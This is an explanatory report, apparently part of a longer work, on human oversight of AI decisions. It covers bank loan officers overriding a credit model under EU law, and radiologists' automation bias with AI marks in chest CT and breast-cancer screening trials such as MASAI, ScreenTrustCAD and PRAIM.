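When the AI's errors are especially serious, a smaller share of overrides has to be right for overriding to be worthwhile. If failing to correct an error does ten times as much harm as a mistaken override, more than one override in 11 has to be right.

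How cases reach a person also affects which errors get corrected. If officers look only at decisions that customers complain about, they will see wrong refusals but not wrong approvals, because customers don't complain about getting a loan. An officer who has only a short time to stop each decision may see both kinds of error but not have time to examine either. The bank can test whether overrides work as a safeguard by giving officers a random sample of the model's decisions and enough time to read the files.

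### What European law allows

Suppose the bank also lends in Germany, and a baker in Munich applies for a loan in her own name. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, limits how far the bank can leave the decision to its model. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

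A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a specific law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the decision. A bank can therefore still use the override and division rules for loans to individuals, but it has to show that one of these conditions is met and give applicants a real way to reach a human.

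Giving a person the final say doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders a score predicting whether someone will repay. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. The Court reasoned that applicants could otherwise be left without an explanation, because the bank would count as the decision-maker but only the agency would know how the score worked.

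That ruling concerned a score from an outside company. If the bank builds its own model, the more direct question is whether its officers take a meaningful part in the decision. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. An officer who approves every output in ten seconds would probably not meet that standard.

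This creates a conflict for the bank if the model is much more accurate than the officers. The bank makes the fewest errors when officers nearly always follow the model, but the more they follow it, the more it looks like the real decision-maker. Frequent rejections of its output are good evidence that officers are deciding for themselves, even if most of those rejections are wrong. The tie-breaker arrangement may ease this conflict, because every final answer comes from an officer who had not seen the model's output. However, the model still determines which files get a second reading, and the Court has not ruled on such an arrangement.

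The EU's AI Act adds requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, as Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's trade association, points out. The current text of Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name (European Commission, *Article 14*).

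The AI Act doesn't require people to override the AI often or well. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and so doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The experiments on reliance support that concern. Knowing that people over-rely on AI doesn't give an officer more time or a better way to tell which outputs are wrong.

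Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people in a crowd by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, whereas in the tie-breaker arrangement one person's agreement with the AI is enough. Requiring two confirmations will stop more false matches but also reject more true ones. The Act allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

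None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), they were due to take effect for credit scoring in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and other uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and education. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

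If the bank puts its model into service before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if it later makes significant changes to the model's design. Public authorities must bring their existing high-risk systems into line by August 2030, whether or not they change the design. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, so the bank can't wait for the AI Act before deciding how much influence its officers should have over the final decision.

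## Showing AI findings to a radiologist during or after reading

Hospitals, like the bank, have to choose when to show the AI's findings. A radiologist usually makes the final decision on a scan, and the AI acts as her advisor by marking suspicious spots. It might mark a possible tumour on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) or a nodule on a chest CT scan. A nodule is a small round growth that is usually harmless but can be an early lung cancer. Gleeson, Revel and colleagues (2023) report in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* that manufacturers had validated most commercial systems for one of two ways of displaying the findings.

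In *concurrent reading*, the marks are available from the start:

1. The AI analyses the scan before the radiologist reads it.
2. She opens the images and sees the marks with them.
3. She searches the images, judges each mark and writes her report.

In a *second-reader display*, they come later:

1. The radiologist reads the images without marks and records what she finds.
2. She switches on the AI's marks.
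3. She looks again wherever the AI marked something she hadn't, then keeps or changes her findings.

Concurrent reading is therefore AI-first and a second-reader display is human-first. The term "second reader" is confusing because it can also mean an AI that replaces one of the two people who normally read each mammogram in European breast screening. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) examines that arrangement, in which the AI gives its own verdict and a panel settles its disagreements with the human reader. With a second-reader display, one radiologist judges the image before and after seeing the AI's marks, and can dismiss all of them on her own.

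### Reading time and false alarms in chest CT

A second-reader display will usually take longer than reading without AI, because the radiologist does a full reading before she sees the AI's marks and then has to check them. A concurrent display, which shows the marks during the reading, can save time if they speed up her search. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies of nodule detection, one of which tested both displays.

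| | Second-reader display | Concurrent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules found without AI | 21–74% (five studies) | 64–72% (three studies) |
| Nodules found with AI | 38–86% | 80–84% |
| Average change in time per scan | 78 seconds longer (three studies) | 11 seconds shorter (two studies) |

Neither change in time was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for concurrent reading ran from about eight minutes saved to eight minutes lost, so a hospital can't tell from it whether concurrent reading would save time. Four of the five studies that counted false alarms found 0.05 to 1.86 more per scan with AI.

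The two columns also differ in the age of the software. The second-reader studies go back to 2010 and include older computer-aided detection, while the concurrent ones date from 2020 to 2022. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the older programs searched for features that people had defined by hand, such as a lesion's size or texture, whereas modern systems learn the features from examples. The wide range for second-reader displays is partly due to the capabilities of the older software.

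A comparison is fairer when the same radiologists use the same software in both displays. Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, describe such a study by Hsu and colleagues in Taiwan. Three residents and three experienced radiologists read scans without AI and then saw its marks (second-reader display). Eight weeks later, they read the scans again with the marks visible from the start (concurrent display). On the lung screening scans, they found 80% of nodules with the second-reader display and 79% with the concurrent display. They correctly cleared 82% and 81% of people without nodules, respectively.

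On this evidence, timing hardly affects overall accuracy, and a busy department could reasonably choose the quicker display. But the evidence comes from only 57 screening scans, and the totals combine the scans the AI got right with those it got wrong, so reliance could differ with timing even though overall accuracy hardly does.

Concurrent reading was faster than reading without AI in two other experiments that Geppert and colleagues reviewed. The median time fell from 160 to 86 seconds in one, and the average fell from 132 to 98 seconds in the other. Radiologists also found more nodules but raised more false alarms. From results like these, Geppert and colleagues estimated the effect of using AI to screen a million people for lung cancer, of whom 0.5% had the disease. Radiologists would find 150 to 750 more cancers and put 59,700 to 79,600 more people without cancer under surveillance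 or further investigation, or about 80 to 530 people for each extra cancer found. The range is wide because it comes from two studies with different software. All 11 studies in the review had a high risk of bias.

Marks made by people have similar effects. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* (2017), radiologists in a UK lung-screening trial saw nodules that radiographers had marked. Most of the radiologists found more nodules and they read faster, but they also reported more false alarms. The trade-off seems to come from reading an image that is already marked, whether by a person or by AI.

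### Cancers that the AI doesn't mark

Recent mammography experiments have had conflicting results on whether concurrent AI saves time. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tracked radiologists' eyes and found that with AI, they spent more time on the areas it marked and less on the rest of the breast. They took 30.8 seconds per mammogram with AI and 29.4 without it, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), a Singapore study, found that AI cut consultants' average time from 81 to 70 seconds and junior residents' from 70 to 50. Readers saved 18 seconds on mammograms without cancer and 11 on those with it.

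Looking less at unmarked areas is efficient if the AI has marked everything important. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested what happens when it hasn't. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with marks from a commercial system. The set deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. Readers found a median of 71% of those cancers without AI and 39% with it. With AI, their eyes also settled on fewer points per second.

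Readers seem to take an unmarked image as reassurance, like a reviewer's silence. But the AI here missed 14 of 40 cancers, far more than a hospital should tolerate. If an AI missed 10 of 100 cancers and readers reacted the same way, they would overlook about three more of those 10. To make up for that, they would have to find about three more of the other 90.

The false marks did no such harm. On healthy mammograms that the AI had marked, the readers' specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Each mark came with a suspicion score from 10 to 100, and readers may have taken a low score as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI. With AI, whose three marks scored 10, 35 and 35, only two did. Familiarity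 with the images could also have contributed, because everyone did the AI-assisted reading second.

Readers took 25 seconds on mammograms with no AI marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. They therefore spent the least time on unmarked images, where careful reading is most needed to catch a cancer the AI missed. The researchers recommend adjusting AI systems to miss fewer cancers without showing more marks. This would take a more accurate AI, because lowering the threshold for marking would add marks.

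### Wrong suggestions and experienced radiologists

An AI can also suggest how serious a finding is. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

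| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups did almost equally well. A hospital that tested its staff only on scans the AI got right would therefore see little difference between junior and senior radiologists. When the suggestions were wrong, more experienced readers did better, but even the very experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms.

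The size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the AI was simulated and that 12 errors in 40 is a high rate. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them some reason to trust the next. They never rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right alone.

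Later studies with other tasks found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in the brain. On scans that the AI had wrongly marked, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" 63% of the time without AI and 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* mentions a study from Milan in which mammogram readers followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases.

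Experience helps readers resist wrong AI findings, but it helps less when the AI supplies a category than when it marks a spot they can inspect. This comparison draws on small experiments with different tasks, so a hospital should treat it as a reason to test its own display with its least experienced readers.

### When a second radiologist sees the first reader's marks

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared marks from an AI with marks from colleagues on mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists with 1 to 25 years' experience and a commercial AI read the mammograms first. Four other radiologists then read every woman's mammograms with a first reader's marks already on them. They could accept or dismiss each mark and add their own, and their decision was final.

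For each second reader, the researchers randomly chose whether a woman's marks came from the AI or from one of the five radiologists. They also named the source for half the cases, chosen at random. All marks were plain boxes, so their appearance didn't reveal the source. Although the researchers call this double reading, the second readers were in effect doing concurrent reading, because they saw the marks before forming their own view.

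| | AI marked first | Radiologist marked first |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by the first reader | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| Healthy breasts cleared by the first reader | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Cancers found in the final decision | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Healthy breasts cleared in the final decision | 79.5% | 83.6% |

The paper's abstract presents the accuracy of final decisions made after the AI had marked first as if it were the AI's own accuracy. Those decisions were right for 80.8% of breasts, compared with 85.0% when a radiologist had marked first. Much of the gap comes from the AI's false marks. The researchers had set its threshold so that it would find about as many cancers as the average radiologist, but at that setting it raised nearly twice as many false alarms.

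The first readers, human and AI together, raised 394 false alarms and missed 52 cancers, counting each breast once for every second reader who judged it. The second readers dismissed 193 of the false alarms and found 20 of the missed cancers, but they also raised 55 new false alarms and dismissed 13 correct marks. All 13 marks had come from the AI, and most were on small masses or faint asymmetries.

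After adjusting for whether the first reader had been right, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high with the AI's marks. They conclude that radiologists scrutinise an AI more closely than a colleague. A simpler possibility is that the AI's mistakes were easier to spot. Second readers dismissed 63% of its marks on large harmless calcium deposits but 21% of those on harmless masses. In half the cases, they also didn't know the source of the marks, which makes special distrust of AI a less likely explanation.

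Naming the source helped second readers correct a first reader's errors. They did so in 19.1% of all cases when they knew the source and 13.6% when they didn't, counting cases with no error to correct. The paper doesn't separate cases where the source was an AI from those where it was a colleague, so it doesn't show that the AI label in particular changed what people accepted. The abstract nevertheless describes the difference as the effect of knowing that the marks came from an AI. Naming the source had no clear effect on the dismissal of real cancers, since seven of the 13 dismissals happened with the source named and six without.

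It would be reasonable for the label on a mark to affect how much weight second readers give it. The radiologists marked 84.3% of cancers and 15.5% of healthy breasts, so a mark from one of them multiplies the odds of cancer by about 5.4 (84.3/15.5). The AI marked 83.6% and 28.5%, so its marks multiply the odds by about 2.9. The second readers had seen a summary of the AI's accuracy before they began. A reader who knew these figures should give a colleague's mark more weight than the AI's, but she can do so only if the screen shows whose mark it is.

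Nobody in the study read the mammograms without marks, so the study can't show whether second readers would have done better alone. The readers also had no earlier mammograms and saw far more cancers than usual. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that in ordinary screening, decisions like these would lead to 208 in 1,000 women being recalled for further tests when AI made the marks, and 168 when a radiologist did. English screening centres recall about 40 in 1,000. The comparison between the two kinds of marks is more trustworthy than either estimated rate.

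### Human second readers follow colleagues too

Radiologists can influence one another's readings even without AI. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covered 1.1 million women at 43 English screening centres, where the software can hide the first reader's opinion from the second. Among women at their first screening, when the first reader wanted a recall, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that opinion and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader saw no problem, the second recalled 2.3% of these women either way.

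Copying a recall matters because centres send disagreements to other readers for a decision. If the second reader copies a false alarm, the case often skips that check. Among women recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the software hid the first opinion and 20.6% when it didn't, while the overall share of women found to have cancer was about the same. Hiding the opinion may not have caused all of this difference, because first readers also recalled fewer women at centres where their opinions would be hidden, so the centres may have differed in other ways.

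First readers seem to have more influence when they are more senior than the second reader. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, examined 83,265 screenings in north-east Scotland, where second readers don't see the first reader's opinion unless they choose to look. Second readers agreed more with colleagues who had more experience than they did, and less with those who had less. If both judged independently, their agreement shouldn't depend on which of them read first. The software didn't record who had looked at the first opinion, and pairs who agreed more didn't find detectably fewer or more cancers.

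Marks made by radiologists also influence other readers, and may do so more than marks made by AI. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, second readers agreed with 93% of the radiologists' readings and 80% of the AI's, partly because the AI was wrong more often. But they never dismissed a cancer that a radiologist had marked.

The English second readers showed no sign of becoming less careful when a colleague had found nothing suspicious, but the readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment found far fewer of the cancers that the AI left unmarked. The two results may not conflict, because Cooper and colleagues counted recalls among all women. Nearly all of these women were healthy, so a few extra missed cancers would barely have changed the 2.3% figure.

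### Four settings for the display

In deciding when to show AI findings, a hospital can first consider how much time its radiologists have. If showing them after the initial reading adds 78 seconds per scan, a radiologist who reads 40 scans a day would spend about 52 more minutes reading. The extra time may be worthwhile for trainees, who are the most easily misled and need practice searching images themselves. Showing the findings during reading is easier to justify for experienced radiologists with a long queue, provided that the AI misses few cancers and the hospital has checked how often its own radiologists catch the ones the AI misses.

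Radiologists should be able to hide the marks in either display, because a box or coloured overlay can cover what they need to see. But hiding marks they have already seen doesn't undo the marks' influence. Readers in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment could switch off the heatmap, as images in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show, and wrong suggestions still misled them. Gommers's team is comparing showing the marks at once with keeping them hidden until the radiologist asks for them, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*.

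With a second-reader display, the software should save the radiologist's first reading before it shows any marks. Otherwise a hurried radiologist can open the marks early and read concurrently without anyone noticing. A stricter lock would let her add findings but not delete any, so that she couldn't drop a cancer she had already seen because the AI hadn't marked it. It would also keep false alarms that she would have been right to withdraw. Asking for a reason before each deletion is a sensible compromise, though these studies didn't test it. The lock may matter less than getting radiologists to take correct marks seriously, since the veterinary radiologists who judged first changed fewer than 1% of their answers after seeing the AI's output.

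The display should show whether a mark came from an AI or a person, and how often marks from that source are correct at the threshold in use. Leaving out a colleague's name would keep the useful information and give a junior radiologist less reason to defer to rank.

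## Letting AI sort or independently read screening scans

European guidelines recommend that two people read every screening mammogram, a practice called double reading. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman gets a normal result. If they disagree about recalling her for more tests, a third reader (arbitration) or a panel (consensus discussion) reviews the images and decides. In some programmes, including Germany's, a panel reviews every scan that either reader flags, even when both want a recall.

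Double reading finds more cancers than single reading but takes a lot of work. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one more cancer for about every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists, so researchers have looked for ways to let AI do some of the reading.

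### What the remaining radiologist knows

AI can save radiologists' readings in three ways, which differ in how much the remaining radiologist knows about the AI's result.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the radiologist knows when she reads | Room for over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Sends low-risk scans to one reader and high-risk scans to two | Usually the AI's risk score, sometimes its marks | She may search a low-risk scan less carefully, and no colleague will check it |
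| Independent second reader | Replaces one of the two readers | Nothing about the AI's result | She can't copy the AI, but may take less care because it will also read the scan. The arbitration panel can follow it wrongly |
| AI-only clearance | Gives low-risk scans a normal result | She never reads those scans | The programme depends entirely on the AI for them |

Even if the AI's scores were hidden, a radiologist working through a list of scans for single reading would know that the AI had rated them all low-risk.

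### Sorting scans in the MASAI trial

The largest randomised trial with results is MASAI, which took place in Sweden's national screening programme in 2021 and 2022. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading and analysed 105,915 of them. AI-supported reading worked like this:

1. A commercial system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level.
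2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologist could see the score. She first read the images without marks, and for scores of 8 to 10 she then saw marks on suspicious areas.
4. She cleared the woman, recalled her or asked for a consensus meeting. Her instructions were to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores, except for obvious false alarms.

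In both groups, a second reader could see the first reader's assessment, as is usual in that region.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some grew after the scan, and others were visible on it. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so reducing the workload would not justify a higher rate of them.

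| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covered the cancers found at screening. The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the 2025 paper's figures, along with a 44.2% cut in readings. That is close to the 45% the sorting rule implies, since one reading for 90% of women and two for 10% averages 1.1 readings per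 woman instead of two.

The MASAI trial was designed to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its aim, but it didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but much of it came from extra detections at screening. The published rates imply that AI-supported reading found about 75 more cancers at screening, while there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Even with no fall in interval cancers, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Many of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help those women. Others might never have caused harm. Among the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues counted 41 extra cancers,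 22 of them in situ, meaning they had not invaded the surrounding tissue. More encouragingly, Gommers and colleagues counted fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), although they didn't test these differences.

MASAI shows that the whole package worked at least as well as double reading, with far less work, but it can't show which part found the extra cancers. Sorting removes the second reader from nine in ten examinations, which saves work but doesn't directly find cancers. The gain could have come from the marks, the displayed scores or the instruction to recall the top 1%. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, that instruction made recall the default for about 400, and readers recalled 861 in total. Readers may also have looked harder at examinations they knew were high-risk. A hospital that adopted the sorting without the marks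 and the recall rule would be using an arrangement that MASAI did not test. The trial also used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at one reading centre.

For the same reason, MASAI does not measure over-reliance. Earlier research with the same version of the AI found that 87–90% of screen-detected cancers were in examinations the AI scored 10. If the same were true in Sweden, about one in every 1,400 to 1,800 examinations with lower scores would contain a detectable cancer. A radiologist who knows this has good reason to read them quickly, but she is the only person who can catch the AI's mistakes.

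If seeing a low score made radiologists miss half of those cancers, the programme would detect about 0.3 fewer cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the trial's overall gain of 1.4. Over-reliance on low scores could therefore be common without showing in the totals. To measure it, researchers would need some radiologists to read similar low-risk scans without knowing the AI's score.

### Replacing one of the two readers

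In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and an AI system, Insight MMG, independently read mammograms from 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). The radiologists didn't know the AI's result when they first read a scan. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's score and marks in front of them and decided whether to recall the woman.

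Because all three read every scan, the researchers could work out which cancers each combination of readers would have sent to the panel.

| First readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| The AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), replacing one radiologist with the AI led to 4% more cancers being found (95% confidence interval from no change to 9% more) and about 4% fewer recalls. This suggests that an independent AI reader is about as good as a second radiologist. The AI made different mistakes from the radiologists, and the panel filtered out most of its false alarms.

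The study is a limited guide to what would happen if a hospital removed a radiologist. The researchers counted only cancers that at least one of the three readers flagged, so they couldn't estimate how many all three missed. They had also used older scans to set the AI's threshold so that a radiologist and the AI together would find slightly more cancers than two radiologists. Another hospital would have to set its own threshold.

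Most importantly for reliance, every radiologist in the study had a human colleague reading the same scan. A radiologist whose only partner is an AI might become more careful, because no other person will look at the scan unless it is flagged. She might also become less careful if she thinks the AI rarely misses anything. The blind first reading prevents her from anchoring on the AI's answer, but it doesn't control how much effort she puts into her own reading.

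### When only the AI wants a recall

When AI reads scans independently, the panel has to decide what to do when the AI flags a scan and the radiologist doesn't. The AI can contribute most in these cases because they include the cancers that the radiologist overlooked, but they also include most of the AI's false alarms.

The Stockholm panels were reluctant to act on the AI alone. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues followed 5,489 flagged scans through panel discussion. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

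| Who flagged the scan | Scans | Panel recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% | 283 |

Panels recalled women three times as often when one radiologist had flagged the scan as when only the AI had. Yet the AI's flags led to twice as many cancer diagnoses. Panels also recalled more than half of the women whom both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, and only nine of those 360 women had cancer. The panels seem to have given too little weight to the AI's reading, both when it flagged a scan and when it did not.

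The 22% figure overstates how accurate the AI's flags were, however. If a panel recalls only the few most convincing scans, a high share of the recalled women will have cancer, even if the panel was right to dismiss all the rest. Whether panels dismissed too many depends on how many cancers were among the other 1,800 scans that only the AI had flagged. The researchers planned to check this against interval cancers. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they also acknowledged that panels may have recalled fewer of these women because the signs were harder for a radiologist to see, not because the panels mistrusted the AI. A hospital could test the two explanations by hiding whether the AI or a radiologist had raised the flag in a random half of discussions.

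The panels' caution could make the AI look better in the study than it would be in practice. In the study, 61 cancers were found after the AI and one of the two radiologists flagged the scan. In about half of these cases, the radiologist was presumably the one whom the AI would replace, so in practice the panel would see only the AI's flag. If panels dismissed 11 of those 30 or so cancers, the advantage over two radiologists would disappear.

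*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a later British study, tested the panel's role directly. In it, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from a set of 50,000 women whose later health was already known. After arbitration, an AI second reader was no worse than a human one in sensitivity or specificity, within a 5% margin. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* reports that disagreements between a person and the AI needed a third expert more often than disagreements between two people, which offset some of the saved work. The accuracy result is reassuring, but the women had been screened years earlier, so the arbitrators knew their decisions would not affect anyone's care.

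Arbitration protects women from the AI's false alarms, but it may also dismiss cancers that only the AI found. Unlike the second officer in the tie-breaker arrangement, these panels see the AI's output before they decide. The AI's marks are useful because a reader may not notice a faint cancer until it is pointed out. Panels should also know how often flags raised only by the AI have turned out to be cancer, including among women the panel didn't recall.

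### A normal tag and a safety net in Germany

The German PRAIM study sent the AI's objections to the radiologist who had just cleared the scan, before any panel met. Eisemann and colleagues compared 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read with AI support and 201,079 whose scans nobody did. Two radiologists still read every scan. The AI, Vara MG, supported them in two ways:

- It tagged scans it considered clearly unsuspicious as "normal" in the list of scans waiting to be read. Across the study, 57% got this tag.
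- It ran a "safety net" for about 1.5% of scans that it considered highly suspicious. The radiologist read these without marks. If she cleared one, an alert showed her the suspicious area and asked her to reconsider.

The normal tag makes the AI an advisor that gives its assessment first, while the safety net makes it a reviewer. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI support and 38.3 without it. In situ cancers accounted for more than half of the extra detections, which raises the same doubt as in MASAI about how many of them needed treatment.

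These comparisons are weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software. Some read the scans tagged "normal" in that software and switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because that program had better tools for difficult images. The group without AI therefore received a larger share of suspicious scans. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to adjust for the AI's rating and for which radiologists read each scan. Several checks gave similar results, but no adjustment can guarantee that the groups were otherwise alike.

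In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, though in some cases the other radiologist might have flagged the scan. Nobody knows yet whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts, because some of the women involved may have had cancers that will appear before or at their next screening.

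The normal tag is the more likely source of over-reliance. Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read a scan tagged "normal" and 30 seconds to read one with neither a tag nor an alert. This difference doesn't show that the radiologists were careless, because scans without suspicious features are quicker to read anyway, and the software couldn't record reading times for radiologists working without AI.

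The study's cancer counts allow a rough check on whether the tag made radiologists overlook cancers. Among scans that the AI rated normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women with AI support and 25 in 107,164 women without it. At the rate found without AI support, the group with it would have had about 36 cancers, or 16 more than radiologists found. Over-reliance on the tag could explain that gap. But the difference is of borderline statistical significance, and radiologists may have moved odd-looking scans to their usual software despite the tag. Even if over-reliance explains the whole gap, the safety net led to far more cancer diagnoses than the tag prevented.

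### Clearing scans without a radiologist

If radiologists find only 20 cancers among 155,000 scans tagged "normal", a programme might reasonably ask whether they need to read those scans. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the AI's normal tag had been the final result, radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Recalls would have been 15% lower, because radiologists had recalled 1,905 women whose scans the AI tagged normal.

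Other studies have had similar results. If AI had been the sole first reader in ScreenTrustCAD, it would have sent about 5% of scans to the panel and found 246 cancers, four fewer than two radiologists. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. Sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist would have cut readings by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

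These results were all calculated from scans that people had already read. They count the cancers that radiologists found and the AI would have missed, but a real programme would also change how people read the remaining scans. Removing more than half of the scans, nearly all from healthy women, would more than double the share of the remaining scans that show cancer, and radiologists tend to flag more scans when cancer is more common.

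*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* gives an extreme example. Without AI, radiologists reread 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They flagged 59%, while the radiologists who had read the same mammograms during ordinary screening had flagged 34%. The rereading radiologists caught more of the cancers (84% against 64%) but cleared fewer of the healthy women (67% against 96%). In practice, the calculated fall in recalls might therefore be smaller, and detection might be higher.

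Letting AI clear scans alone removes the risk that a radiologist will skim a scan because the AI rated it low, but also the chance that she will correct the AI. In PRAIM, radiologists made such a correction for about one in 7,700 women whose scans the AI had tagged as normal. A programme could decide that radiologists' time would save more lives elsewhere, but it would then need another way to discover faults in the AI, such as having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans. Without such a sample, the first sign of a fault would be a rise in interval cancers a year or more later.

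### England's EDITH trial

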